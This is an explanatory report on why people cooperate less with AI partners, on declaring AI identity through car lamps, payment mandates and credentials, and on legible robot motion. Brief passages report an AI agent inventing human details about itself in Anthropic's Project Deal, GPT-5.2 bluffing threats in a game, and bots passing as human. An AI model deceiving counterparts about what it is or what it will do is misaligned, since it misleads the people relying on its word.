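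People often cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine, a tendency that researchers call the machine penalty. *The art of compensation* summarises a review of more than 90 experiments with computer players, in which people became more selfish and tried to exploit the machines. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a review from October 2026, still describes the penalty as a recurrent finding.

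### Expecting kindness and exploiting it

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested two explanations: that people might protect themselves because they expect machines to be selfish, or that they might take advantage of machines because they expect them to cooperate. Nearly 2,000 people took part in nine experiments using five games. Each person played with either an anonymous person or an AI whose choices imitated those of earlier human players. In four of the games, participants also predicted what their partner would do.

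In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who then either splits the points evenly, at 70 each, or takes 100 and leaves the first with nothing. Each point was worth two cents. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken had the same structure as the versions above. In the Stag Hunt, two players who cooperate get 100 each, a player who defects gets 50 regardless of what the other does, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing.

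| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. The clearest result comes from the second player in the Trust game, who already knows that the first has cooperated and so does not risk being exploited. Three-quarters repaid a person's trust, but only a third repaid an AI's. The 13-point gaps in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are weaker evidence. Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, and two-tailed tests would put both p-values just above the usual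 0.05 threshold.

In the Stag Hunt, defecting against a cooperative partner would have put people 50 points ahead of that partner but earned them 50 points less than cooperating. Most people cooperated, which rules out the alternative explanation that they simply want to beat machines.

A final game, Reciprocity, tested how people respond to pure kindness. The second player could take a risk for the first with no prospect of gaining from it, and the first then either split the proceeds equally or kept everything. Of the first players who reached this choice, 43% shared with a person and 22% with an AI. Those who kept everything reported less guilt if their partner was an AI.

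Guilt can be included in the payoffs as a loss of points. In the Chicken game that Karpus and colleagues used, both players get 70 points if both yield and nothing if both go. If only one yields, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100. Suppose a driver thinks the other car will yield with probability 0.7. Yielding is worth 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 20 = 55 points to her and going is worth 70, so she should go. If she also loses *g* points to guilt when she takes advantage of a car that yields, going is worth only 0.7 × (100 − *g*), and she yields once *g* is above about 21. A lower *g* towards machines would produce the penalty even if her expectations stayed the same. It would also explain why it matters in a single Prisoner's Dilemma whether the partner is a human or a machine, which in theory should make no difference if people care only about points.

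Guilt may not be the full explanation. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people might see a person's cooperation as a sacrifice that deserves a return, but a machine's cooperation as just what its programmers made it do.

The size of *g* probably depends on where the driver lives. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues found that participants in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with people, while participants in Japan treated the two alike. A taxi company that trained its model on drivers in California might therefore misjudge drivers in Tokyo.

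### A repeated game with GPT-5.2

Nobody in those experiments could talk to their partner or meet it again. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, allowed both. Between March and June 2026, 234 participants in two British laboratories each played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Most played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and knew it. The person's points come first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
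|---|---|---|
| **Person cooperates** | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| **Person defects** | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

After each round the game continued with probability 0.8, so it lasted five rounds on average and nobody knew which round would be the last. That makes cooperation possible even between selfish players. Suppose that the partner plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other side defects and then defecting for good. If δ is the chance of another round, someone who always cooperates can expect 30/(1 − δ) points. Someone who always defects gets 37 once and 17 in every later round, or 37 + 17δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

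δ ≥ (37 − 30) / (37 − 17) = 0.35.

At 0.8 the totals are 150 and 105, so players can comfortably sustain cooperation. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and a player's choice between the two depends on what they expect the partner to do. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger with probability *q* and otherwise always defects. Grim trigger is then worth 150*q* + 68(1 − *q*), and always defecting is worth 105*q* + 85(1 − *q*). Grim trigger is better if *q* is above about 0.27, so it can be the better choice even when the partner is more likely to always defect.

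The four treatments differed in the partner and in when the players could chat:

| Partner | Chat | Participants | Rounds in which the person cooperated | Commonest strategies (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 49% | Always defect (40%), grim trigger (40%) |
| GPT-5.2 | Once, before each game | 72 | 84% | Grim trigger (56%) |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% | Always cooperate (40%) |
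| Person | Before every round | 54 | 76% | Tit-for-tat (40%) |

GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in roughly 90% or more of games in every treatment, so the differences between treatments came from the people. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the person almost always defected first.

This resembles the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found, but here it was a mistake because GPT-5.2 retaliated, usually for several rounds. Against a partner that answers defection with defection, someone who always defects can expect to earn 45 points (£3.60) less per game than someone who cooperates. Some participants seem to have worked this out. Without chat, the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three.

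One chat did much more than that, but a second or third added almost nothing. In an earlier experiment between people with the same payoffs, by Dvorak and Fehrler, chatting before every round raised cooperation by 11 points over a single chat. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the difference to the AI's predictability. It opened cooperatively, followed the rule it had stated and rarely defected first, so further chats had little to repair. This explanation is a plausible guess, because they did not ask participants what they expected of the AI.

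The chat records support only part of it. When players could talk before every round, they kept their promises to cooperate if the other side did 98% of the time, but carried out their threats to punish a defection only half the time. Anwar and Georgalos describe this as participants keeping their promises and bluffing with their threats. However, their breakdown by speaker shows that GPT-5.2 made all but about 14 of the 558 threats in that treatment and nearly all of the conditional promises, so the AI did most of the bluffing, and people could rely on its promises to cooperate more than on its threats to punish.

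### Keeping score with people and not with the AI

With chat before every round, the most common strategy against a person was tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Its estimated share against the AI, GPT-5.2, was zero. Unconditional cooperation was more common against the AI (40%) than against a person (15%). People seem to have tracked and reciprocated each other's moves, but not GPT-5.2's.

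Anwar and Georgalos estimated these shares by finding the mixture of six strategies that best fitted people's choices, allowing for occasional slips. This method has trouble when cooperation is very common, because tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation all produce the same moves until someone defects. The three can be distinguished only in rounds that follow a defection, which made up 16% of rounds against the AI and 29% against a person. Some people classed as unconditional cooperators may therefore never have had a reason to retaliate. The fall in tit-for-tat is statistically clear (p = 0.001), but the rise in unconditional cooperation is not (p = 0.062). A company would be rash to conclude that 40% of people would put up with being cheated by its agent.

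Overall, people cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with a person, but this difference was at the edge of statistical significance, and it was only 3 points in the last three games. These results show no sign of a machine penalty. However, the two treatments in which people chatted with the AI took place in Lancaster and the other two in Birmingham, so the main comparisons are also between two groups of students. Differences between the students could easily explain the 8-point effect of the partner, though they are unlikely to explain the 35-point effect of chat.

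Anwar and Georgalos write that the machine penalty disappears with communication, but their experiment also had no games between people without chat, so it cannot show that there was a penalty to begin with. In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, people without chat cooperated with each other only 26% of the time, well below the 49% with GPT-5.2. But their game randomly reversed one move in ten, which makes cooperation harder to sustain, so the two figures are not comparable.

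### Talk, repetition or newer models?

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) showed that very simple messages can help people and machines cooperate. The researchers first compared 25 algorithms in repeated games and picked the best all-rounder, S++. This algorithm has a set of ready-made strategies. It rules out those that seem unable to meet a payoff target it has learned, follows one of the rest for a while, then chooses again. When S++ was paired with people, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. People paired with each other also failed to cooperate consistently.

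Crandall and colleagues then gave the algorithm a fixed list of messages, each tied to what its current strategy was about to do. The new version, S#, also favoured strategies that fitted its partner's latest proposal. They tested it in three studies with 220 participants and 472 repeated games. In the last study, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise. Pairs of S# did better still, largely because they did what they said they would and kept cooperating once they had started, which many people failed to do.

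However, the computer interface hid who was playing, and many participants could not tell S# from a person. The study therefore shows that a machine can talk well enough to win cooperation, but not that talk overcomes the penalty once people know they are talking to a machine. Anwar and Georgalos's experiment is better evidence on that point because their participants did know. Anwar and Georgalos also cite work by Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov in which communication raised cooperation with language models even in games played only once, so its effect does not depend entirely on repetition.

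Repetition can also make exploitation unprofitable. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56% of the time when they kept the same partner and 29% when partners changed. A selfish person has the same reason to cooperate with a machine that retaliates as with a person who does. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) also found that incentives reduce the bias against partners whom people take for machines. But repetition works slowly if people have to discover the retaliation for themselves, as the participants who played GPT-5.2 without chat did.

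People in groups may treat a machine no differently from a human member. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that when members see only anonymous totals, cooperation depends on what the group does, not on whether a partner is labelled as an AI.

Newer models are the least convincing explanation. In a game played once without chat, a person decides before seeing anything the model does, so a better model can help only through its reputation. GPT-5.2 is far more capable than anything available to Crandall and colleagues, yet people still defected in half of all rounds when they could not talk to it. A proper test would compare an old and a new model in the same chats, but Anwar and Georgalos used only one model.

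The most likely explanation is that talking helps people agree quickly on an arrangement, and dealing with each other repeatedly makes it worth keeping. If so, the result should also apply to a shop that deals with the same buying agent every week. It is less likely to apply at the junction, where the driver cannot talk to the taxi and will probably never meet that car again. She may meet the same software every morning, but unless it treats her differently after she cuts in, she has no reason to stop doing it. Cutting in like this is a milder form of the bullying that automated cars can face.

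### The person behind the machine

A self-driving taxi earns money for its company and a shopping agent saves money for its user, so exploiting either can cost a person money. But in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) found that the instructions of 132 out of 160 studies told participants nothing about where the machine's earnings went.

They then ran an experiment with 1,198 people that varied only this. Participants chose repeatedly between a selfish and a more generous way of dividing money, either without any prior move by the partner or in response to one:

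| Partner | Who receives the partner's money | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Person | That person | 29.9% |
| Machine | Another participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Not stated | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine keeps it | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

Participants who were better off than their partner would give up about 53p to raise the partner's payoff by £1 if the partner was a person. If the partner was a machine, they would give up about 31p when a person received its payoff, and almost nothing when nobody did or when participants weren't told. In those last two cases, they also showed no tendency to return kindness.

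Refusing to share money with a machine hardly seems unfair if nobody receives the money. The gap between 30% and 24% is more informative because a person loses out in both cases if the money isn't shared. It suggests that much of the penalty against machines in older experiments came from a reasonable belief that no one would be hurt, and a smaller part from a response to the machine itself.

People can find it convenient to believe that a machine is acting for no one. When von Schenk and colleagues told participants nothing about the money, 42% said afterwards that nobody received it. Among 150 outsiders who read the same instructions but had no money at stake, only 18% thought so. An agent that doesn't say whom it is acting for makes this belief easy to adopt.

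Naming an institution seems to help less than naming a person. In four of their experiments, Karpus and colleagues told half the participants that the AI earned money for an institution it represented. People still exploited it in the Trust game. They were more cooperative in Chicken, but Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to a general rise in caution and goodwill during the pandemic.

In the main experiment of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for a real participant, who received whatever it earned. Other players still cooperated less when ChatGPT decided. Cooperation fell from 56% to 49% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 76% to 70% in the Stag Hunt, and the share who trusted their partner in a Trust game fell from 74% to 62%. The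 drop disappeared when people could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding.

Unlike Karpus and colleagues, Dvorak and colleagues found that people also expected less kindness from ChatGPT than from a person, so mistrust played a part alongside exploitation. The results may differ because each participant in the Dvorak study made decisions for a human and a ChatGPT opponent side by side, which draws attention to the contrast. Karpus and colleagues also had only roughly 100 people per group, so they could easily have missed a modest difference in expectations. They found a 7-point difference in their Prisoner's Dilemma, but it was not statistically significant.

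People were not significantly more or less generous when the other participant had chosen to hand the decision to ChatGPT than when the computer had assigned the decision to ChatGPT at random, so they don't seem to have been punishing the owner for delegating. Tailoring ChatGPT to its owner's answers to seven questions about personality and values didn't restore cooperation, although people thought the tailored version matched its owner better.

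None of these experiments tested a supervised assistant. Dvorak and colleagues' results suggest that people react mainly to who makes the decision. If so, they might treat an assistant more like a person when they know that its user reads every proposal. This guess would be easy to test.

People may also object to some decisions by machines more than to others. Niszczota (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked people to judge how appropriate decisions were when a language model made them for someone. They judged a machine's division of money less appropriate than a person's if the other side had no say in it, but they considered it no less appropriate for a machine to reject an offer than for a person. A bicycle buyer's assistant can therefore probably turn down a poor price without causing more offence than its user would.

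## Declaring what one is: labels, lights and credentials

An agent could reduce its counterpart's guesswork by declaring what it is. A useful declaration to the bicycle seller would cover four things: whether the buyer is a machine, whether a person is supervising it now, what it may commit to, and who is responsible if something goes wrong. "I am an AI" covers only the first. An assistant that needs its user's approval and an agent with its own budget can both truthfully say this, but only the agent with the budget can close the deal on its own.

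The missing answers can change what a counterpart should do. In the junction example, the driver thought supervised and driverless cars equally likely, and expected a supervised car to go with probability 0.2 and a driverless one with probability 0.02. If the other car could signal only that software was driving, she would rule out an ordinary human-driven car and estimate the probability that it will go as 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11. That is just above her threshold of 1/10, so she would wait. If the car could also signal that nobody was supervising it, her estimate would fall to 0.02 and she would go.

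### Lamps for automated driving

Drivers often settle right of way with a nod or a wave. The German motoring club ADAC (2025) points out in its position on marker lights that this doesn't work with an automated car, because everyone on board is a passenger and nothing they do affects how the car responds. The problem is probably worst at Level 3. An empty driver's seat at least suggests that the car is driving itself, but a Level 3 car has somebody behind the wheel who might wave another driver through without being in control.

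The usual proposal is a blue-green lamp that lights up when the automated system is driving. SAE International's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025) is the latest version of voluntary guidelines first published in 2019. According to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, Mercedes-Benz tested turquoise lamps on cars with its Drive Pilot system in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025.

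Potter also describes a rule that NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, drafted in October 2026. It would let carmakers fit four to eight steady cyan lamps across the front, back and sides, which could be lit only while nobody is expected to watch the road. That answers the first two of the seller's four questions, at least for people inside the car. Because the lamps would be optional, a car with no cyan lamps lit might be human-driven, supervised or driverless.

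The United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules is still working on its own rules for marker lamps on vehicles with automated driving systems (ADS). A June draft from GTB, an international group of lighting experts, would require front and rear lamps and prohibit manual switches (*ADS marker lamps*, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a September draft covers lamps only "if fitted" and would tentatively let countries ban them. The task force had the lamps on its agenda again on 26 November.

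Chinese regulators, by contrast, have banned blue exterior lights on new models because they may distract other drivers and cause accidents, according to Caixin's *China Bans Assisted Driving Indicator Lights Amid Safety Concerns* (2026). TechNode's *China reportedly moves to bar blue ADAS lights* (2026) reports that the authorities were still deciding what to do about cars already sold.

The Chinese lights also had a different meaning. The Chinese motoring site News18a reports that all the mass-produced models with these lights had only Level 2 systems. A blue light in Shanghai therefore meant that a person was supposed to be watching the road, whereas a cyan lamp in California would mean that nobody had to. Someone who learned the signal in one place could misread it in the other.

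### Whether drivers treat a marked car differently

Waymo's taxis are in effect labelled, because the sensors on their roofs make them easy to recognise. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 nine-second recordings from Waymo's cars for moments when a human driver changed lanes in front of another vehicle. They found 706 cases in front of the Waymo and 3,172 in front of human-driven vehicles nearby. The median gap was smaller in front of the Waymo, at 7.58 metres compared with 9.57 metres for the others. When the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

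Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers either exploit the taxi's caution or trust its brakes, but relative speed could also explain their behaviour. The drivers who cut in front of a Waymo were typically about 7 km/h faster than it, compared with about 4 km/h for those who cut in front of people, and a car that is pulling away needs less room. Matching cases by the speed of the vehicle behind does not remove this difference in relative speed. Gaps under 5 metres were also rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1% against 14.4%), which would be unexpected if drivers were recklessly exploiting it. The recordings do not show whether the drivers had noticed what kind of car it was.

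How drivers respond to an automated car seems to depend a great deal on what experimenters tell them about it. *In the driver's mind* (2024) reviews studies of how large a gap drivers need before they pull out at a junction without traffic lights. In two of them, by Soni and colleagues and by Trende and colleagues, drivers accepted shorter gaps in front of automated cars. Both teams had told participants how the automated car would behave, to influence how they saw it. Three studies that gave no such information found no significant difference.

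Soni and colleagues ran a "Wizard of Oz" experiment in the Netherlands, in which a person secretly does the work of the supposed machine. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reports that they also saw drivers merge abruptly in front of the car. Another team doubted that the car's driving explained this and attributed it to how much each driver trusted the technology. The two views may be compatible, since a label may have little effect on its own but let people act on what they already believe about automated cars. If so, the effect of a lamp will grow as drivers get to know robotaxis, and a trial in a city without them will underestimate it.

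In a Chinese survey of 4,865 people, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, 64.0% of drivers agreed that they would change lanes to avoid a car with an automated system driving, 78.1% of cyclists said they would slow down, and 72.3% of pedestrians reported hesitating. Even polite reactions like these would slow traffic if they persisted. But few respondents can have had much experience with such cars. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), most cyclists who met a car with no driver did not react differently, and some didn't notice that the driver was missing.

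### Displays for pedestrians

Pedestrians care less about who is driving a car than about whether it will stop, so designers have tried external displays that show both. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication*, a review of such experiments, describes a strip of lights along the top of the windscreen. The middle of the strip stayed lit to show that the car was in automated mode. The lit section widened when the car was about to yield and shrank back when it was about to start. Participants who crossed in front of the car in a parking garage felt less safe when it was automated than when a person drove it, but the strip removed this difference.

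Feeling safe helps pedestrians only if the display is right. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) had 60 people each make 50 crossings in a virtual-reality room. The approaching car began to yield 33 or 43 metres away, or did not yield at all. In half the design, the display came on a second before the car began to slow, so pedestrians had only the display to rely on for that second. In the other half, it came on a second after. In two trials, the display lit up but the car kept going. Kaleefathullah and colleagues were looking for what they call misuse, when someone follows the message uncritically and steps into the road. They conclude that such displays can mislead.

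A truthful display can mislead too. A car may slow for the traffic ahead while a pedestrian assumes it is slowing for them. *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024) describes a virtual-reality experiment with 30 people that included this ambiguity and compared a new pulsing light band with the familiar flash of headlights. Neither signal shows whom it is meant for. The car's movement doesn't either, but a pedestrian can keep watching it and change their mind.

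### A purchase with signed mandates

Software can declare much more than a lamp can, because a message has room for details and a cryptographic signature makes them hard to forge. The signer holds a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed exactly this text. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates to show what a person has authorised.

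Suppose that a user wants a reconditioned bicycle from the shop and stays at the screen. In the first version of AP2, the purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The user tells the shopping agent what to look for, and the agent finds a bicycle for $280.
2. The shop puts the bicycle, price and delivery terms in a cart and signs it, which commits the shop to supplying it on those terms.
3. The agent shows the final cart to the user on a trusted screen, outside the agent's control.
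4. The user approves it with a key stored on their own device. The result is a Cart Mandate, tied to this bicycle at this price.
5. A separate Payment Mandate goes to the card network and the bank. It tells them that an AI agent took part and that the user was present.
6. The bank approves the payment, refuses it, or asks the user for a further check such as a one-time code.

If the user wants the agent to make the purchase alone, they sign an Intent Mandate in advance instead. This might authorise the agent to buy a bicycle with a medium frame for up to $300 before Sunday. It also contains the agent's restatement of the request, so that the user can catch a misunderstanding before signing. When a suitable bicycle appears, the agent shows the shop the Intent Mandate and completes the purchase. The bank learns from the Payment Mandate that the user was not present, and can treat the payment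 as riskier.

One field in the Intent Mandate records whether the user must still confirm the final cart, which nearly answers the second question for the seller. If the user must confirm, the buyer is a supervised assistant and the seller should keep the listing up; otherwise, the agent can complete the purchase within the stated limits. A shop that doubts whether its bicycle fits the request can also require the user to come back and confirm, which makes an autonomous buyer a supervised one for that purchase.

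The mandates also help with the fourth question, although they don't decide who pays for a mistake. A user who signed the exact cart has little basis for complaining that the agent chose the wrong bicycle. If they signed only an intent, a dispute will be about whether the bicycle matched it, and people can disagree about what "medium frame" means. A signature also shows only that someone approved the cart, and they may not have read it.

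If a shop can see from an agent's credential that the agent may spend up to $300, it has little reason to sell the agent a bicycle for $280. The agent can partly solve this problem by showing the shop a signed statement that it may pay $280, without revealing its $300 limit.

### Identifiers and autonomy certificates

Unlike a mandate, which covers one purchase, an identifier stays with an agent across many encounters, so others can look up its record or find someone to complain to. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed giving one to each running instance of an AI system, such as a particular chat session, rather than only to the underlying model. This makes sense because two instances of the same model can have different users, instructions and budgets.

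In a simple identification scheme, an operator publishes a public key and its agent signs every request it sends to a website. The site can then check that the request came from that operator's agent. The internet company Cloudflare has promoted a scheme of this kind, called Web Bot Auth. The site learns which company runs the agent but not which customer sent it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) addresses that gap with three linked credentials: one for the user, one for the agent, and one in which the user delegates specific powers to the agent. Anyone who receives all three can trace the agent's authority back to a person.

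None of these credentials would show how independently an agent normally works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. To get one, a developer would give an outside body a private copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning arguments and evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate, which other agents could then read. A new tool or setting could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again.

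Feng and colleagues sketch a test that determines an agent's level of autonomy by how much help it needs with a set of tasks. The agent first attempts the tasks alone, and counts as fully autonomous if it reaches a required success rate. If it fails, a standby user approves or rejects its proposals in the next round, then gives more guidance in each later round until the agent succeeds.

This seems to confuse autonomy with capability, which Feng and colleagues are otherwise careful to separate. A clumsy agent that never asks for help would fail the first round, so it could not count as fully autonomous, even though it would act without asking anyone once deployed. A counterpart most needs a warning about this sort of agent. A better test would record when the agent acts without permission, whether or not it succeeds. And since the certificate states only the agent's maximum level of autonomy,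 the seller would still have to ask whether anyone is supervising the agent today.

### Duties to disclose, and what disclosure costs

The law mostly deals with whether people know they are talking to an AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. California's narrower bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Utah requires some businesses to answer truthfully when a customer clearly asks whether they are talking to an AI.

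These rules don't clearly cover supervised assistants. California defines a bot as an online account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. If an assistant writes every message but its user reads and approves each one, it is debatable whether the account qualifies as a bot. The rules are meant to protect people, so they don't require one agent to identify itself to another.

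Disclosing that an agent is a bot can make people less willing to cooperate with it. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with either a person or a bot. They told some participants the truth about their partner and lied to the others, which separates the effect of the label from the effect of the partner's behaviour. Bots presented as human were better than real people at getting their partners to cooperate. This advantage disappeared when participants knew they were playing a bot, and it did not return over the course of the game, even though the bot kept behaving cooperatively.

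The machine penalty had cost both sides money, and the obvious way to avoid it was to lie about being a machine. The argument against lying is that people are entitled to decide how to treat a machine. Someone who would have kept their points if they had known they were dealing with one did not really choose to share them. A company that profits from the lie also harms everyone else, because each bot that passes as a person makes a real person's word a little less credible. An agent also invented human details about itself outside the laboratory, in Project Deal, Anthropic's experiment with a market run by agents.

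Later evidence on whether disclosure reduces cooperation is mixed. In Dvorak and colleagues' games, people cooperated less with ChatGPT, but this drop vanished when they couldn't tell who was deciding. Disclosure therefore still reduced cooperation with far more capable models, at least in games without conversation. Anwar and Georgalos's results show that an agent can be open about what it is and still win a lot of cooperation once people can talk to it. But no group played GPT-5.2 believing it was human, so the results don't show whether openness reduced cooperation.

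An AI agent might lose less by declaring itself if it also says whom it is acting for. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, people were less generous to a machine than to a person when they weren't told who would receive the machine's earnings. Telling them that the earnings went to another participant closed nearly two-thirds of that gap. "I am an AI, and I'm buying this for a student who will ride it to work" may therefore do better than "I am an AI", provided the claim about the student is true.

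### How declarations fail

Anyone can buy a coloured light, and a post from Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, shows turquoise lamps on vehicles that have no working automated driving system. Some owners may just like the look, but others could use the lamps to mislead police into thinking they are allowed to look away from the road, for example to use a phone. The UN drafts require the lamps to switch on automatically, which stops owners of automated cars from lighting them at the wrong moment but doesn't stop other drivers from fitting similar lights bought from an accessory shop.

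The driver at the junction should go only if she is more than about 71% sure that the other car is driverless. She can therefore act on a lit lamp even if some are fake, as long as more than about 71% of lit lamps are genuine. If the share is lower, driverless taxis lose the benefit of their lamps.

A declaration can also be true when the agent makes it and false by the time someone relies on it. Suppose a user signs an Intent Mandate for a bicycle on Monday, then buys a neighbour's on Tuesday. If they forget to cancel the mandate, the agent may buy a second bicycle on Wednesday with a valid signature. Short expiry dates help, but they mean more interruptions for the user. On the road, the risky period is the Level 3 handover, which takes a person several seconds. A lamp that goes off when the car requests a takeover signals to other drivers that someone should be watching the road, perhaps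 before that person has looked up.

Accurate labels can also make vehicles a target. China's automotive standards committee warned that other drivers were more likely to target cars with the blue light, according to Internet Info Agency's *National Auto Standards Committee Proposes Regulating "Blue Lights" to Enhance Road Safety* (2026). Carmakers have made similar objections at the UN. Their position paper, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R48*, lists violence against the vehicles, robbery of driverless lorries and fake lamps among the risks, and says that nobody has demonstrated a net safety benefit on real roads. Carmakers have an interest in avoiding a new requirement, but their last point looks fair on the evidence so far.

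If the lamps are optional, the companies whose cars other drivers exploit most have the most reason to leave them off. A mandatory lamp would remove that choice, but the taxi could then no longer pass for an ordinary car. Regulators could also limit who receives a declaration. Police officers and firefighters at a crash need to know immediately that nobody in the car can move it, and a coded radio signal could reach them without alerting drivers who might cut in. AP2 already separates its audiences this way, with one mandate for the shop and another for the bank.

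## Making intentions easy to read

A driver who knows from a label that a taxi is driverless still has to work out whether it is about to turn, stop or pull away. The way the taxi moves might show this. Similarly, a robot arm's movements might show what it is about to do as it reaches across a shared workbench, and the messages from a buyer's agent can show more or less clearly what it is trying to do.

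In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that predictability and legibility are different properties and often conflict. *Predictability* is how well a robot's behaviour matches what an observer who knows its goal would expect. *Legibility* is how quickly and confidently an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the behaviour. Before this paper, roboticists had often treated legibility as a by-product of predictability.

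Suppose a robot hand reaches for the right-hand cup of two that stand close together. Anyone who knew the target would expect the hand to go straight there. But someone who didn't know couldn't tell which cup it was reaching for until it was nearly there, because the straight paths to the two cups look much the same. If the hand swings out to the right at the start, the target is clear much sooner, although nobody would expect the detour.

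### From a path to a goal

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn both definitions into numbers. Let ξ be a path and ξ(*t*) the hand's position at time *t*. The cost *C*[ξ] represents how inefficient the path looks to an observer. For simple reaching movements they use

*C*[ξ] = ½ ∫ |ξ′(*t*)|² d*t*,

where ξ′(*t*) is the hand's velocity and the integral runs over the whole movement. If the movement has to take a fixed time, the cheapest path is a straight line at constant speed. People generally expect others to act efficiently, so a cheaper path is a more predictable one:

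predictability(ξ) = exp(−*C*[ξ])

Legibility takes more work. The observer has seen the hand move from its start *S* to its present position *Q*, and wants the probability that it is heading for a goal *G*. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the prior probability *P*(*G*) times the probability of seeing this partial path if *G* were the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa calculate the second factor as the share of all paths from *S* to *G* that begin in this way, with each path weighted by exp(−cost). (This is the noisy-rational model of choice again, applied to whole paths with λ = 1.) Since nobody can add up every possible path, they let the cheapest one stand in for the rest, which gives

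*P*(*G* | path from *S* to *Q*) = (1/*Z*) × *P*(*G*) × exp(−*C*[path from *S* to *Q*] − *V*(*Q*, *G*)) / exp(−*V*(*S*, *G*)).

Here *V*(*Q*, *G*) is the lowest possible cost of getting from *Q* to *G*, *V*(*S*, *G*) is the lowest possible cost of getting from the start *S* to *G*, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. A goal's probability therefore depends only on how much the movement has reduced the cost of reaching it, and rises with that reduction.

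In the example, suppose the two cups are equally likely and the cost of reaching either from the start is 10. Part of the way along the direct path, the remaining cost is 6 to the true goal and 6.5 to the other cup. The true goal then has a probability of e⁴ / (e⁴ + e³·⁵), or about 62%. On an exaggerated path, the remaining costs are 6.2 and 7.7, and the probability rises to about 82% because the hand is only slightly further from the true goal but much further from the other cup.

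The exaggerated path is longer, which makes the reach less predictable. If the hand has already travelled 4.3 units along it, compared with 4 along the direct path, the whole reach will be at least 10.5 units long instead of 10. Its predictability score is then about 39% lower.

The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, *G*\*, over the whole movement:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ *P*(*G*\* | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

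The weight *f*(*t*) makes early moments count for more, because an observer can do less with information that arrives late. A common choice is *T* − *t*, where *T* is the duration of the movement. With invented probabilities for the later moments, a ten-second reach might look like this:

| Seconds since the start | Weight | True goal, direct path | True goal, exaggerated path |
|---|---|---|---|
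| 0 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 62% | 82% |
| 7 | 3 | 80% | 93% |
| 9 | 1 | 95% | 97% |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.60** | **0.68** |

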